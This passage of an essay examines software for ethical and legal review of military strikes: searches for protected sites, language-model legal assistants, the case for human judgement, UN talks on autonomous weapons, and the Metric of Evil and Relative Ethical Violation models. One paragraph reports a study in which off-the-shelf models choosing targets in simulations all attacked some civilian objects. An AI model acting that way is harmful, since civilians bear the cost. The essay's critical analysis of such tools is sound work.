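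In a thinly populated area with good records, $b$ might be 0.1 and $c$ 0.9, so about one clean result in 90 would miss a protected site. In a town where the war has forced clinics and schools to move, $b$ might be 0.4 and $c$ only 0.5, so one clean result in four would miss a protected site. These numbers are invented, but in general the search is least reliable where many civilians live and records are out of date.

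The software's settings can also produce a false all-clear. A search radius of 100 metres would miss this clinic even with a perfect list. A radius of five kilometres would include it, but also every other listed site in the town, and the analyst might stop reading. A radius based only on the bomb's own blast also doesn't account for secondary explosions.

Palantir acknowledges that the No Strike List can be out of date, and suggests adding phone locations and recent images. This helps if the new source can show what the old one missed, whereas three lists copied from the same old map provide only one piece of evidence. Phone data have gaps too, since a building with no phones detected at night may be empty or may be in a district without electricity.

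A better display would show when someone last verified the records for that area, and distinguish "checked and found nothing" from "no recent data". *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations* includes a similar safeguard, which requires further validation before the system recommends an air strike. In the depot example, that might mean sending a drone over the street or telephoning the district health office, and people would have to do some of that work.

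David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who directed air operations over Afghanistan, doubts that such tools would matter in a war with China. He told the magazine that there could be thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, and that many would be infrastructure or commanders in deep bunkers far from civilians. He is probably right about the bunkers, but ports and railway yards often lie inside cities, and the more targets there are, the less able a staff is to search the area around each one by hand. The number of targets is a bigger problem for the people who have to follow up the software's warnings than for the software itself.

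### Language models as legal assistants

Athena AI's checker and the site search handle questions that programmers foresaw. A language model can take a question in ordinary words, which makes it attractive to lawyers with a long manual and little time. A typical assistant searches a collection of approved documents for passages related to the question, then gives them to the model, which drafts an answer and may cite them.

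For the depot, a judge advocate might ask what rules apply to a strike 120 metres from a clinic. The assistant could retrieve the rules that protect medical facilities, the duty to take precautions and the order that states who may approve a strike with the expected number of casualties, then draft a memorandum. It could also list facts missing from the file, such as the age of the intelligence. This list may be more useful than a fluent memorandum, because judge advocates do much of their work by asking about such facts.

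The draft can be wrong even if the model knows the law. The search may miss a recent change to the rules of engagement, or the model may cite a real passage for a rule that the passage doesn't contain. If the file includes a check against an outdated list that found no protected sites nearby, the assistant will probably write that there are none. A commander then has a map and a legal memorandum that agree, and may treat them as independent confirmations even though both rely on the same list.

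Armed forces have begun to provide this kind of software. *LegAId*, a University of Amsterdam research project on it, names GenAI.mil, which it says American officers must use, and DefGPT, a Dutch military model. *LegAId* predicts that commanders will use chatbots to look up their state's legal position, get a legal assessment of a planned operation or draft a report afterwards. The Air Force JAG Corps' *Navigating Large Language Models, Client Confidentiality, and Controlled Unclassified Information* covers everyday legal practice. It predicts that lawyers will increasingly think that using an approved model serves a client's interests, but says they must still protect the client's information.

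An earlier project came closer to reviewing targets. The U.S. Air Force paid the company VISIMO to work with West Point on a tool that would read targeting packages, the sets of slides and images that staff assemble on each target. Alex Heit, a vice president of the company, told Federal News Network that another review might have prevented the strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital, which he attributed to a mistake with the coordinates. Software is well suited to comparing coordinates. But Heit also wanted the program to report that a strike was the right step under the law before a person made the decision. A lawyer would find that conclusion about the whole case harder to check than a warning that two coordinates don't match. The project was still a proof of concept at the time of the interview.

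No published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare lawyers' target reviews with and without such an assistant. Most existing tests evaluate models on other tasks. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, for example, off-the-shelf models chose targets in simulated conflicts, and every model attacked some civilian objects. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, write that companies don't test models on the law of war when deciding whether they are safe enough to sell. They want tests of the whole arrangement, including the data, the people, the chain of command and the time allowed. For a legal software assistant, this would mean giving lawyers files with known defects and a realistic deadline, then counting the defects they caught.

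A good draft would still not give commanders the independent advice they get from a lawyer. General Joseph Votel (2026) told an audience of military lawyers that legal advice is valuable because the adviser is independent and will speak candidly when a line is near, even under intense pressure. A model can write a warning, but if someone deletes it, the model can't go to the commander in person to raise the concern.

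### Structured questions without automation

Reviewers can also improve their work without any software. Anthony Lang, a professor at the University of St Andrews, helped develop the Ethical Decision Assessment Framework for British military planners, with funding from the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The framework draws on virtue ethics, the tradition of judging actions by the character they express, in which good conduct often lies between two opposite faults.

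The University of St Andrews gives the example of choosing sources. Planners are "casual" if they accept the usual authorities without question, and "dismissive" if they ignore established expertise. The "authoritative" approach, between the two, is to use established sources critically while looking for other kinds of knowledge, including knowledge of the local culture.

This applies to the missing clinic. A casual reviewer accepts the search that found no clinic, while a dismissive one decides that official lists are worthless and trusts a hunch. An authoritative reviewer uses the list, asks when it was last updated for this district, and finds someone who knows where sick residents now go. The reviewer could save the clinic this way even if the headquarters has no software beyond a spreadsheet.

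The framework therefore competes with the software for money and attention. A search tool gives reviewers more information, whereas the framework is meant to change how they use it. The framework can also lead them to question the commander's aim, which a search around a target won't do. But it can't find a clinic that nobody on the team has heard of, and a team under pressure may answer its questions by rote.

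There is little evidence of how well the framework works. Planners tried it in a 2022 war game at the Maritime Warfare Centre in Fareham, alongside military observers, defence officials and several non-governmental organisations. The university reports general support and informal comments that the framework helped participants evaluate their actions where law and policy were unclear. It doesn't report whether they made better decisions than a group without it. An armed force could find out in a small trial by giving one team the site search, a second the questions and a third both, and planting the same outdated list in every file.

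### Whether the tools save staff

The tools surely save hours of searching. How many people an armed force can then release depends on what else the tools require, and on how many targets it decides to attack. Suppose a team needs two hours to search by hand around each of 20 targets a day. Software cuts each search to five minutes, but someone must spend half an hour per target checking what it finds, and two people must work eight hours a day to keep the additional data current. With these invented figures, the daily work looks like this:

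| Hours of work per day | By hand, 20 targets | With software, 20 targets | With software, 40 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 40 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Checking the findings | included above | 10 | 20 |
| Maintaining the additional data | none | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 40 | 27.7 | 39.3 |

The software saves about 12 hours, or one and a half working days, at 20 targets, but almost nothing at 40, although the same team covers twice as many targets. The table also leaves out the time spent weighing each target. If a lawyer and a commander need half an hour to discuss each one, going from 20 to 40 adds ten hours of meetings, which faster searches can't shorten.

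A headquarters that shares its data with ten others would spend much less on maintenance than this estimate assumes, while one in a city full of displaced people might spend more. But an estimate that counts only the time saved in searching will exaggerate the saving. This applies to the Pentagon's claim that its new tools cut the time needed to validate civilian data by 97 percent in an exercise. Shoker and Dorsey say no one has independently verified that claim.

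Military estimates of labour saved often concern work other than ethical review. *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) examines an experimental system with which one operator managed 17 uncrewed vehicles in a 2018 exercise. A single vehicle usually needs about four people, so Gaetjens and colleagues calculate that one operator could replace 68, but those people would have operated vehicles, not reviewed targets. The system also led its operator through nine steps based on the law of war before releasing a weapon. Another module checked plans against policy, though in the exercise it covered only airspace and routes. Gaetjens and colleagues also suggest that a less efficient algorithm may sometimes be better if it fits the way people ought to make the decision.

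The tools might still replace reviewers, even if their makers don't intend it. An article on DVIDS, the U.S. military's media service, predicts that in a large war scattered command posts and poor communications will limit the support lawyers can give. A commander who can't reach a lawyer might use legal assistant software on a laptop instead. That would remove the software's main safeguard, which is a lawyer who reads the draft and can spot a missing rule.

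The law may have the opposite effect. Attackers must take feasible precautions, and Shoker and Dorsey argue that when technology makes more precautions feasible, it can raise the standard by which others judge an attack. A commander who can search around a target in five minutes will find it harder to claim that there was no time to look. If the search finds a clinic, or records that nobody has updated since the fighting began, it may also be feasible to send someone to check, if the headquarters still employs people who can do it.

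## The case for keeping the weighing of lives with people

Suppose the software does everything its makers promise at the ammunition depot. It finds the clinic, counts the people who sleep there and retrieves the right rules. That still leaves the question of whether stopping the shells justifies two expected deaths. Many lawyers, officers and humanitarian organisations hold that a person must decide this. They give four separate reasons, only some of which would still apply if the software improved greatly.

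### What a reasonable commander would conclude

The two sides of a proportionality judgement have no common unit. Deaths, injuries and wrecked homes count against an attack, while the advantage may be a week without shelling, or a road that the enemy can no longer use. The treaty bans "excessive" harm without specifying how much harm a given advantage can justify. Lawyers therefore ask what a reasonable military commander would have concluded in the same circumstances and with the same information. The Red Cross's commentary on the treaty gives commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement, to be exercised with common sense and good faith.

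Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support systems may reduce proportionality judgements to arithmetic. She argues that these judgements require a commander to reason in words about one particular situation, while the software translates the situation into numbers. A commander who relies on the numbers may stop reasoning and approve an attack that looks justified on the screen but breaks the law.

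She regards the software as the latest step in a longer history. During the Vietnam War, the American military scored villages for enemy presence and government control. The scores were based on subjective reports, and some of the people who supplied them manipulated the data, so the tables looked precise but did not show what was happening on the ground. Critics called the mistake of focusing on what can be counted and treating everything else as unimportant the McNamara fallacy, after the Secretary of Defense at the time.

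In later wars, American commanders used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which they had to ask a superior before striking. The number varied with the type of target and the population density around it, and was sometimes zero. It determined who could approve a strike and was never meant to determine whether the strike was lawful. The Pentagon had dropped it from its doctrine by 2018.

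Dorsey worries about how such a number affects the people who use it. Suppose the cut-off for the depot is ten expected deaths. Dropping one large bomb at midday, with fifteen expected deaths, would need a general's approval. A staff in a hurry finds that the same bomb would probably kill nine at dusk, and the strike goes ahead. Everyone has followed the procedure, but nobody has considered using the pair of small bombs at three in the morning, which would probably kill two people. The duty of precaution requires the staff to look for less harmful options first, and only then to weigh the remaining harm against the military advantage.

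Defenders of software can point out that numerical limits sometimes protect people. With a cut-off of zero, even a tired commander must telephone a general before accepting any civilian deaths. Defenders can also argue that unlike things can be weighed by calculation, since people compare them every day. A health service that pays for one drug and refuses another has limited what it will spend on a year of life, even if nobody has written the limit down. A commander who accepts two deaths to stop the shelling but refuses fifteen has also roughly shown a limit. A program could learn to predict such limits if reasonable commanders set them consistently. If they don't, whether a family survives may depend on which officer is on duty.

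This seems right but incomplete. A program may still predict well without a common unit, but the lack of one does show that a prediction isn't a reason, which matters when a case differs from earlier ones. If the clinic is the only place treating a cholera outbreak, a commander can see that two deaths among its nurses would lead to many more later. A program trained on past strikes may not account for cholera unless somebody included it.

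Lawyers could also disagree about what the proportionality rule requires. On one reading, the people who plan or decide on an attack must make the assessment themselves, in good faith. On another, an attack is lawful if a reasonable commander could have approved it, however the decision was actually made. Dorsey's position depends on the first reading. On the second, a sufficiently good program could satisfy the rule without any person making the assessment.

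### Someone who understands what killing is

Some opponents of automated killing would object even to a program that never misapplied the law. They think anyone who takes a life owes the victim a decision by someone who understands what death is. A program doesn't understand this, so the people it selects suffer a wrong on top of losing their lives. A defendant might feel the same about a court that convicted people by software, because nobody would have considered him even if every verdict were correct.

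UN Secretary-General António Guterres said it is "morally repugnant" for machines to take a life "without human control and judgement", according to Al-Monitor. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2025) speaks of "fundamental ethical concerns for humanity".

Ramos (2026) makes this case from a soldier's perspective in *We Shot the Wrong People*. When a child crouches beside a road, he writes, a soldier wonders whether the child is playing, hurt or planting a bomb, while a computer compares pixels with learned patterns. In his words, "AI computes; it does not judge." But his own story also shows the limits of human understanding. In August 2009 his Ranger platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same place, and he authorised them to fire. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were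 wounded. Ramos grants that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, and he objects only to letting it make the decision.

Ronald Arkin, whose group built the ethical governor, takes the comparison much further. He argues that fear and rage overwhelm soldiers, and he cites surveys in which military personnel admitted to caring little about the laws of war. French, who holds a chair in ethics at Case Western Reserve University, answers in *War and Technology* that he is comparing flawed people with robots that exist only in theory. She writes that violations are exceptional in well-disciplined units and that better training and leadership can make them rarer. French is right that no one has yet compared soldiers with actual robots, but her objection will hold only until someone does.

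Rage also has less to do with ethical review than with combat. The staff who plan the attack on the depot work at desks, where fatigue and haste are more likely than rage. But people at desks can still become exhausted and distressed, and software can't. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) points out that drone pilots who work far from the fighting suffer both, which slows their reactions and leads to mistakes.

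French also argues that the number of errors isn't all that matters. Her example is a program that tells medics whom to treat first. She thinks it would be wrong to use it if it consistently underestimated the chances of one race or sex, even if it made fewer mistakes than people. A targeting program could fail in a similar way if it killed fewer civilians in total but regularly mistook herders who carry rifles for fighters.

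This argument is hardest to defend when the program does better than people and spreads its errors evenly. Suppose that over a month a program's choices would kill five civilians and a human staff's would kill eight. Anyone who insists on the human staff accepts three more deaths so that a person can make the decision, and the three people who die would probably have preferred the program. A defender can say that how the decision is made is only one consideration among several, but then saving enough lives could outweigh it.

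Another difficulty for the argument is that people in war already kill others they never see. The commander who bombs the depot at night knows the two people who die only as an estimate, and for more than a century gunners have fired at people they couldn't see. If this distant and abstract understanding is good enough, the argument requires only that a person stop and take in that the estimate refers to human beings. A reviewer with 72 seconds per target might not have time even for that.

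### Who answers for the strike

When a strike kills the wrong people, somebody has to explain it, and courts or superiors may have to punish somebody. A program can't explain it in a way that would satisfy a victim's family, and punishing a program would be pointless. Zampaglione and colleagues quote an old IBM training manual, which concluded for this reason that a computer must never make a management decision. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, applies the point to weapons in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), saying that real accountability is possible only where people have meaningful control.

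The obvious answer is that people are responsible for what a program does. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the U.S. Army's Command and General Staff School, illustrate this in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They take the puzzle of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one, and replace the bystander with a program that picks the track. Its designer can't escape blame by saying that he "only" designed the model, and neither can the person who handed it the choice. Ringquist and Thompson conclude that the commander must decide because the commander will answer for the decision, but their example also shows that somebody is to blame when the program chooses. The law of war puts its duties on states and individuals, not machines, as ThePrint notes in its report on the United Nations talks, so a state can't avoid responsibility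 by blaming its software.

Investigators can find people to blame, but blaming them may be unfair. Suppose a strike hits a clinic that recently moved into a former shop. The clerk who kept the list of protected sites was two weeks behind. An engineer had chosen the search radius. Months earlier, in another country, a colonel had approved the scales the review program used to score civilian harm. The commander accepted the score. An investigator could name all four and still find that each had acted reasonably.

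That could happen with paper maps too, but software adds two difficulties. First, as with the ethical governor's table, people set the measures before they know the facts of any case. Second, a complex system may behave in ways that nobody programmed. Zampaglione and colleagues describe battle-management software that sets and pursues its own goals, and warn that unexpected behaviour could corrupt those goals and misdirect weapons. It is hard to blame a commander for failing to foresee behaviour that the engineers didn't foresee either.

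An armed force could solve part of this problem with a rule that whoever approves a strike is responsible for everything the software did. Navies traditionally hold a captain responsible when the ship runs aground, even if the captain was asleep. Under such a rule, someone would always be responsible, and that person would have a good reason to check the software's work.

Requiring a commander to approve a machine's assessment wouldn't guarantee an explanation. French quotes the political theorist Elke Schwarz on the "moral vacuum" that opens when technology has determined that a harm is permissible and no one has taken that decision as their own. Schwarz's example is the signature strike, in which forces attack people because their pattern of behaviour resembles a militant's. After the mistake in Afghanistan, Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible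 for it. He could also list what he had relied on, from the intercepts to the snipers' reports. A commander who had approved a score of 0.77 could take the blame just as readily, but might have nothing beyond the score to explain why those people died.

So the accountability argument supports requiring the person who approves a strike to be able to give the reasons for it, though it doesn't show that nobody is responsible when software recommends the strike. Better records and more transparent programs could partly meet this requirement, but someone would still have to understand the records before the attack.

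### Refusing, noticing and staying in practice

In 1992 Colonel Michael Campbell, a U.S. Marine commanding a tank unit in Somalia, received an order to destroy three enemy tanks beside a poor civilian settlement. As his unit came into range, the tanks' turrets swung towards the Americans. His subordinates, and his superiors on the radio, urged him to fire first. He refused because something seemed wrong to him. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out. The crews had left during the night, and the children had been playing inside.

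French, who retells the story, asks how much harder refusal would have been if a targeting system had also firmly identified the tanks as urgent military targets. They were tanks and they were aiming, by every measure such a system was likely to use. Campbell noticed something no one had asked him to look for, perhaps an oddity in how the turrets moved, and he had the authority to act on it.

One story proves little, and people tell this one because the colonel was right. If he had hesitated in front of real crews, his soldiers might have died, and French would not have used the example. The story also shows how strong the pressure to conform already is among people, since everyone else wanted to fire. A program has no promotion to lose, and its designers could make it object every time the evidence conflicts. But it could do nothing if someone ignored the objection, whereas Campbell could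 decline to give the order.

Officers may also lose the ability to notice and refuse. Ringquist and Thompson take this claim from Aristotle, who held that people acquire virtues by exercising them, becoming just, for example, by doing just acts. He distinguished technical skill from practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well. Ringquist and Thompson argue that officers develop practical wisdom by deliberating over hard cases and reflecting on what happened. An officer who repeatedly accepts a program's answer develops a habit of deferring instead. They call the result moral deskilling and expect it even where the program improves decisions, because the officer still loses the practice.

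The Air Force's Cantwell, who held back from bombing the Afghan town, had to judge for himself whether the convoy could wait. An officer who had only approved software recommendations might not know how to begin making that judgment. This lack of practice would show when the software failed, for instance when an enemy jammed the network or learned how to fool the program. For this reason, Ringquist and Thompson want officers to train both with and without AI. They don't want officers to reject it, and add that someone who routinely ignores a useful tool lacks prudence.

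Some evidence for deskilling comes from outside the armed forces. Doctors who had relied on software to help them find signs of cancer became worse at finding them, and analysts who look at images all day can reasonably be expected to lose skill in a similar way. Moral judgement may be different, because a doctor can find out from a biopsy whether a suspicious spot was cancer, while a commander may never learn whether waiting ten days would have been better. Ringquist and Thompson base their case on philosophy and decline to say whether the Israeli officers who used targeting software in Gaza lost any skill. Nobody seems to have measured commanders' moral judgement before and after they began to use such a program.

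Software might even improve commanders' skill at weighing lives. Conroy (2024) told a Red Cross conference that technology gives armed forces an unprecedented ability to protect civilians, if they invest in interfaces built around people and in detailed simulations of the civilian surroundings, where they could test the ethics of a decision before anyone acts on it. A commander could rehearse the depot strike twenty times, see the clinic burn in three of the rehearsals and learn to ask about secondary explosions. Before such tools existed, officers got that experience mainly in real wars, where their mistakes harmed other people. But commanders gain this experience only if they make the choices in the simulation themselves, and the method of Akay and colleagues is designed to avoid that.

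### A program that advises, and one that nobody overrules

How far these arguments apply depends on how a headquarters uses its software. Suppose two headquarters use the same program. In one, the commander reads its recommendations alongside advice from the lawyer and the intelligence officer, and rejects about one in five. In the other, the commander has approved every recommendation for three months. Under the official procedure in both, the program advises and a person decides. Dorsey observes that many people consider advisory systems harmless because they expect a person to catch the errors.

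The first headquarters meets the demand that someone who understands killing make the decision, because its commander knows that people will die and chooses accordingly. Whether the second meets it depends on why the commander there always agrees with the program. A commander who thinks about each strike and finds the program right every time has given the victims the consideration they were owed. If the commander signs without thinking, the victims have not had that consideration, and their deaths are morally no different from those an autonomous weapon causes. The record of approvals would look the same in both cases. A later section covers the evidence on how people treat machine advice.

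The legal argument also applies differently to the two headquarters. If the law requires the people who decide to make a real assessment, they break it by signing without thought, but not by making an assessment that happens to agree with the program. Dorsey's point about numbers, however, also applies to the commander who disagrees one time in five. If the program first gives an estimate of nine deaths, that commander may argue about whether the number is really seven and never ask about a different plan that would kill two. So the legal argument applies to both headquarters, but at this commander's it supports only a warning about how to present the estimate.

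Accountability causes little trouble at the first headquarters because the commander can explain each choice, including the rejections. At the second, a commander who follows the program without thinking can explain only the decision to trust it. That explanation may be adequate if the program has passed demanding tests on similar targets, just as pilots trust instruments that have been well tested. If a superior set a pace that left no time for checking, the explanation is poor and much of the blame belongs to the superior.

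The argument from practice applies to both headquarters, and more fully than the other arguments do. Even the more independent commander now starts with somebody else's answer and gets less practice at forming one from scratch. The argument would hold even if every recommendation were correct, because it concerns what the officers will be able to do later. It also bears most directly on staffing. If the rule is that a person must decide, an armed force can comply by keeping one commander who signs and dismissing all the specialists who might have noticed something wrong.

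### What the Red Cross and governments ask for

Governments have debated human judgement mainly in Geneva, in talks on lethal autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Their users will probably not know who or what the weapons will hit, or when and where, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

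The Red Cross set out its detailed requests in ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It asked governments to keep a draft that the talks had produced, including a ban on using weapons whose effects the users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires, and to add two rules:

- a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people;
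- a restriction of all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

The second rule covers targets that change status, such as a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. An autonomous weapon might not detect that the bus has gone back to civilian use. The ICRC justifies the ban on attacking people by saying it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons wouldn't endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering fighters. It also fears that police forces and criminals would get hold of the weapons. These are mostly arguments about law and error, although the ICRC says its additions also address ethical concerns.

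Paragraph 36 of the draft requires human judgement and control. As Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises it, a responsible chain of command must oversee the weapon so that a person can assess legal compliance and ethical considerations. There must be limits on matters such as the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Only a person may change the targets or mission, and people must be able to switch the weapon off.

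These words leave much open. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that, during the drafting, the chair asked delegations whether people could exercise their judgement indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. If they can, a commander who approves the measures and the area in the morning might have exercised enough judgement for the whole day. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said in September 2026 that the references to human judgement and control create no standard beyond existing law and don't require constant direct control. The delegate added that the text permits autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised earlier.

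American policy is similar. According to Ringquist and Thompson, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow for human judgement over the use of force, but lets commanders choose how much judgement is appropriate. It doesn't require anyone to operate the weapons by hand, and the United States doesn't support a total ban on them.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a later United Nations meeting. The treaty's members met in November to decide what to do with it. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules, and around 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and the treaty's members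 can act only by consensus.

Countries at the UN talks agreed to two more years of work. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so under the mandate the experts will "develop" an instrument. They will also recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed out that, in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

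All of this concerns weapons that attack without further approval. Dorsey notes that the talks under the convention have dealt only with such weapons since 2013, although forces already use advisory software to select and even nominate targets. She cites Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl, who wrote on the ICRC's law and policy blog that this software can provide valuable input on whether a person or object is a lawful target but should never replace human judgement. No treaty text under discussion in Geneva would make their advice legally binding. A state could accept every rule the ICRC proposes for autonomous weapons and still run a headquarters where one officer approves whatever the software recommends, subject only to existing law.

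## Can ethical weight be put into numbers?

Between about 2009 and 2016, researchers at the University of Alabama in Huntsville built two programs that compare military plans on ethical grounds. The U.S. Army paid for the earlier one. Both programs weigh harms by computing a weighted sum. To find the weights, the researchers asked soldiers, scholars and others which of two actions was worse, then searched for the weights that best reproduced their answers.

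### The Metric of Evil

In 2009 Gregory Tackett proposed a measure of the "evil" in military events, in a draft report for an Army research centre. *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making* (Reed and Jones, 2013) describes the Metric of Evil, a program that the university developed from his idea. The program compares two courses of action and reports which is the lesser evil, so that a commander can consider the answer alongside the plans' military merits. A secondary purpose was to reduce the manpower needed for ethical assessments.

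The designers defined evil as harm that someone intends or can anticipate. They listed 27 kinds, including deaths of civilians and soldiers, people left homeless, buildings destroyed and treaties broken. For each kind, the user enters a low estimate, a high estimate, a level of confidence, and whether the harm is intended, anticipated or neither. One plan therefore needs 108 entries, so the Metric would save little manpower unless other software supplied most of them.

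Leaving aside the treatment of uncertainty, the evil of a plan is:

$$E = \sum_i w_i \, n_i^{D} \, m_i^{F}$$

Here $n_i$ is the amount of one kind of harm, such as the number of civilians killed, $m_i$ measures how far the harm is intended, and $w_i$ is the weight of that kind of harm. The exponents $F$ and $D$ adjust the effects of intention and quantity, respectively. A hundred deaths count a hundred times as much as one if $D$ is 1, but only ten times as much if $D$ is 0.5, because the program then takes the square root of the quantity.

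The researchers set these numbers by consulting 35 experts, 20 from the Army and 15 who were professors or religious professionals. The experts rated the actions of each side in historical cases such as the Bay of Pigs invasion and the American operation in Afghanistan. One question was whether the United States had acted more or less evilly than the Taliban. This seems a poor way to learn how a commander should choose between two plans, because the answers may reflect what the experts already thought of the Taliban.

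The researchers then adjusted the numbers until the program agreed with the experts as often as possible. The best version gave 90 percent of the weight to civilian deaths, 7 percent to captured or missing civilians and 3 percent to captured or missing enemy soldiers. The other 24 kinds of harm got no weight, and $D$ was 0.5. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's project page, *Metric of Evil*, reports that one version agreed with the experts about as well as each of three groups of people did.

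At the ammunition depot, an ambush that killed thirty soldiers would rank above a bombing that killed one civilian under these weights. The destruction of the clinic would carry no weight if nobody died in it.

Reed and Jones warned that four historical cases and 35 experts could not support strong generalisations. Some of the experts, especially those trained in psychology or ethics, had trouble with the definition of evil and used their own. The program also gave no reasons for its answers and could not classify both plans as unacceptable. Reed and Jones suggested comparing each plan with model cases that experts agree are permissible or impermissible, so that a plan at least as evil as an impermissible case would fail. But someone would have to find such cases first. The team declined to call the Metric fit for practical use.

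The researchers eventually abandoned the approach because civilian deaths dominated. The experts gave this harm so much weight, and the number of deaths so little, that they seemed to be asking mainly whether a plan meant to kill civilians. The Metric also provided no way to weigh lives against a cause. One participant asked how many casualties the defence of democracy, communism or a warlord's power would justify, which could not be worked out from the list of 27 harms.

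### Four principles in place of 27 harms

Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016), in *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*, introduced a replacement, the Relative Ethical Violation model. It compares two plans by the moral principles they violate:

$$\Delta V_{AB} = \sum_{j=1}^{4} (v_{Bj} - v_{Aj})\, w_j$$

In this equation, $v_{Aj}$ and $v_{Bj}$ are how far plans A and B violate principle $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that principle. A positive total means that B is the worse plan, but according to the article, the model suggests B when the total is positive. This is probably a misprint, because elsewhere in the article a larger weight means a stronger reason to respect a principle. If the software contained the same mistake, the fitted weights would rank the principles in reverse order, and the article gives no results for individual dilemmas that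 would show whether it did. The designers presumably meant the model to pick the plan with the smaller weighted violation.

The simplicity was deliberate. The psychologist Robyn Dawes had found that people are good at picking out the factors that matter but bad at combining them, so adding up a few well-chosen factors can outperform human judges even when the weights are random. One of Dawes's models used graduate students' grades and test scores to predict how teachers would rate them, and its predictions could be checked against the teachers' actual ratings. A commander's choice of the lesser violation can't be checked this way because it gets no such rating afterwards.

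Reed and colleagues took their principles from four sources: the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of basic duties, four principles of medical ethics, an American guide to the law of armed conflict, and the Catholic Catechism's account of just war. A principle scored one point for appearing in either of the general sources and two for appearing in either of the military ones. Those with at least four of the six possible points went into the model:

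- sparing civilians (6 points);
- proportionality (5 points);
- necessity, which requires that an action be militarily necessary and that peaceful means have failed (4 points);
- prospect of success, which forbids inflicting harm for a lost cause (4 points).

This procedure also depended on a weight, because it gave military sources double points. Necessity, prospect of success and avoiding harm to soldiers each appear in two sources, so they would have tied if every source had counted equally. Because of the double points, the procedure included the first two but not avoiding harm to soldiers.

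Reed and colleagues use "proportionality" for damage out of proportion to the enemy's aggression, and that damage can include the deaths of soldiers. This differs from the legal meaning, so the model's weight for proportionality doesn't show how much weight the legal rule carries.

Reed and Jones had criticised MedEthEx, a program for medical ethics, because its users must first decide whether an action violates a duty, and different users may decide differently. The new inputs to the Relative Ethical Violation model raise the same problem. Someone must judge that a plan is disproportionate before the program can add that to its total, so a person has already done much of the weighing.

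### Six dilemmas and 141 respondents

The researchers wrote six dilemmas based on real events, one for each possible pair of principles. In each dilemma, plan A violates one principle of the pair and plan B violates the other.

| Dilemma and its historical basis | Plan A, and what it violates | Plan B, and what it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine blockade (Japan, 1945) | End the blockade: sparing civilians | Continue it: necessity |
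| Border village (Kashmir) | Ground assault: sparing civilians | Air strike: proportionality |
| Stabilisation (Afghanistan) | Sweep the city: sparing civilians | Keep patrolling the countryside: prospect of success |
| Archipelago (Falklands, 1982) | Sink an escorting warship: necessity | Sink a transport: proportionality |
| Last-ditch offensive (Battle of the Bulge) | Surrender: necessity | Counter-attack: prospect of success |
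| Captured crew (the *Mayaguez*, 1975) | Rescue by force: proportionality | Seize a ship and negotiate: prospect of success |

Respondents never saw which principle a plan was supposed to violate, and some of the labels are odd. For example, surrendering was labelled a violation of necessity, the principle that force must be a last resort, and it is hard to see why. An officer who chose the counter-attack because he hated the thought of surrender would have counted as valuing necessity above the prospect of success.

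The survey software also shuffled the dilemmas and the two plans, and named the countries after random colours, avoiding red and blue because of their associations. Respondents could call either plan clearly or somewhat preferable, or say that neither was. The researchers contacted more than 1,000 people and received 141 responses, 51 from military experts, 35 from humanities experts and 55 from others. Respondents took about 17.5 minutes on average, or less than three minutes per dilemma.

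"Expert" was a broad term. Respondents classified themselves, and the military group was open to civilian employees and to anyone with training or experience from military service. An advanced degree in sociology or a job as a counsellor was enough for the humanities group. They may well have had sound judgement, but the researchers did not select respondents for having reviewed targets or plans.

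To fit the model, a program tried all 625 combinations of the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for the four weights. For each one, it randomly split the 86 experts into two halves 300 times and measured how well the model agreed with one half. It then tried about 100 small variations on the best combination, with 1,000 splits each, until the improvements became negligible. The resulting weights were 1.00 for sparing civilians, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and 0 for prospect of success. The researchers had guessed the same order beforehand.

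### How often anyone agreed

Reed and colleagues report agreement as Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which they calculate from the number of agreements $C$ and disagreements $D$:

$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Gamma is 1 if two raters always agree and −1 if they never do. It usually measures how well two rankings match, but here it only restates the share of agreements, which is $(1 + \gamma)/2$. "Clearly preferable" and "somewhat preferable" count as the same answer.

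| Who or what was compared with the experts | Gamma | Share of answers that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Relative Ethical Violation model, fitted weights | −0.065 | 46.8% |
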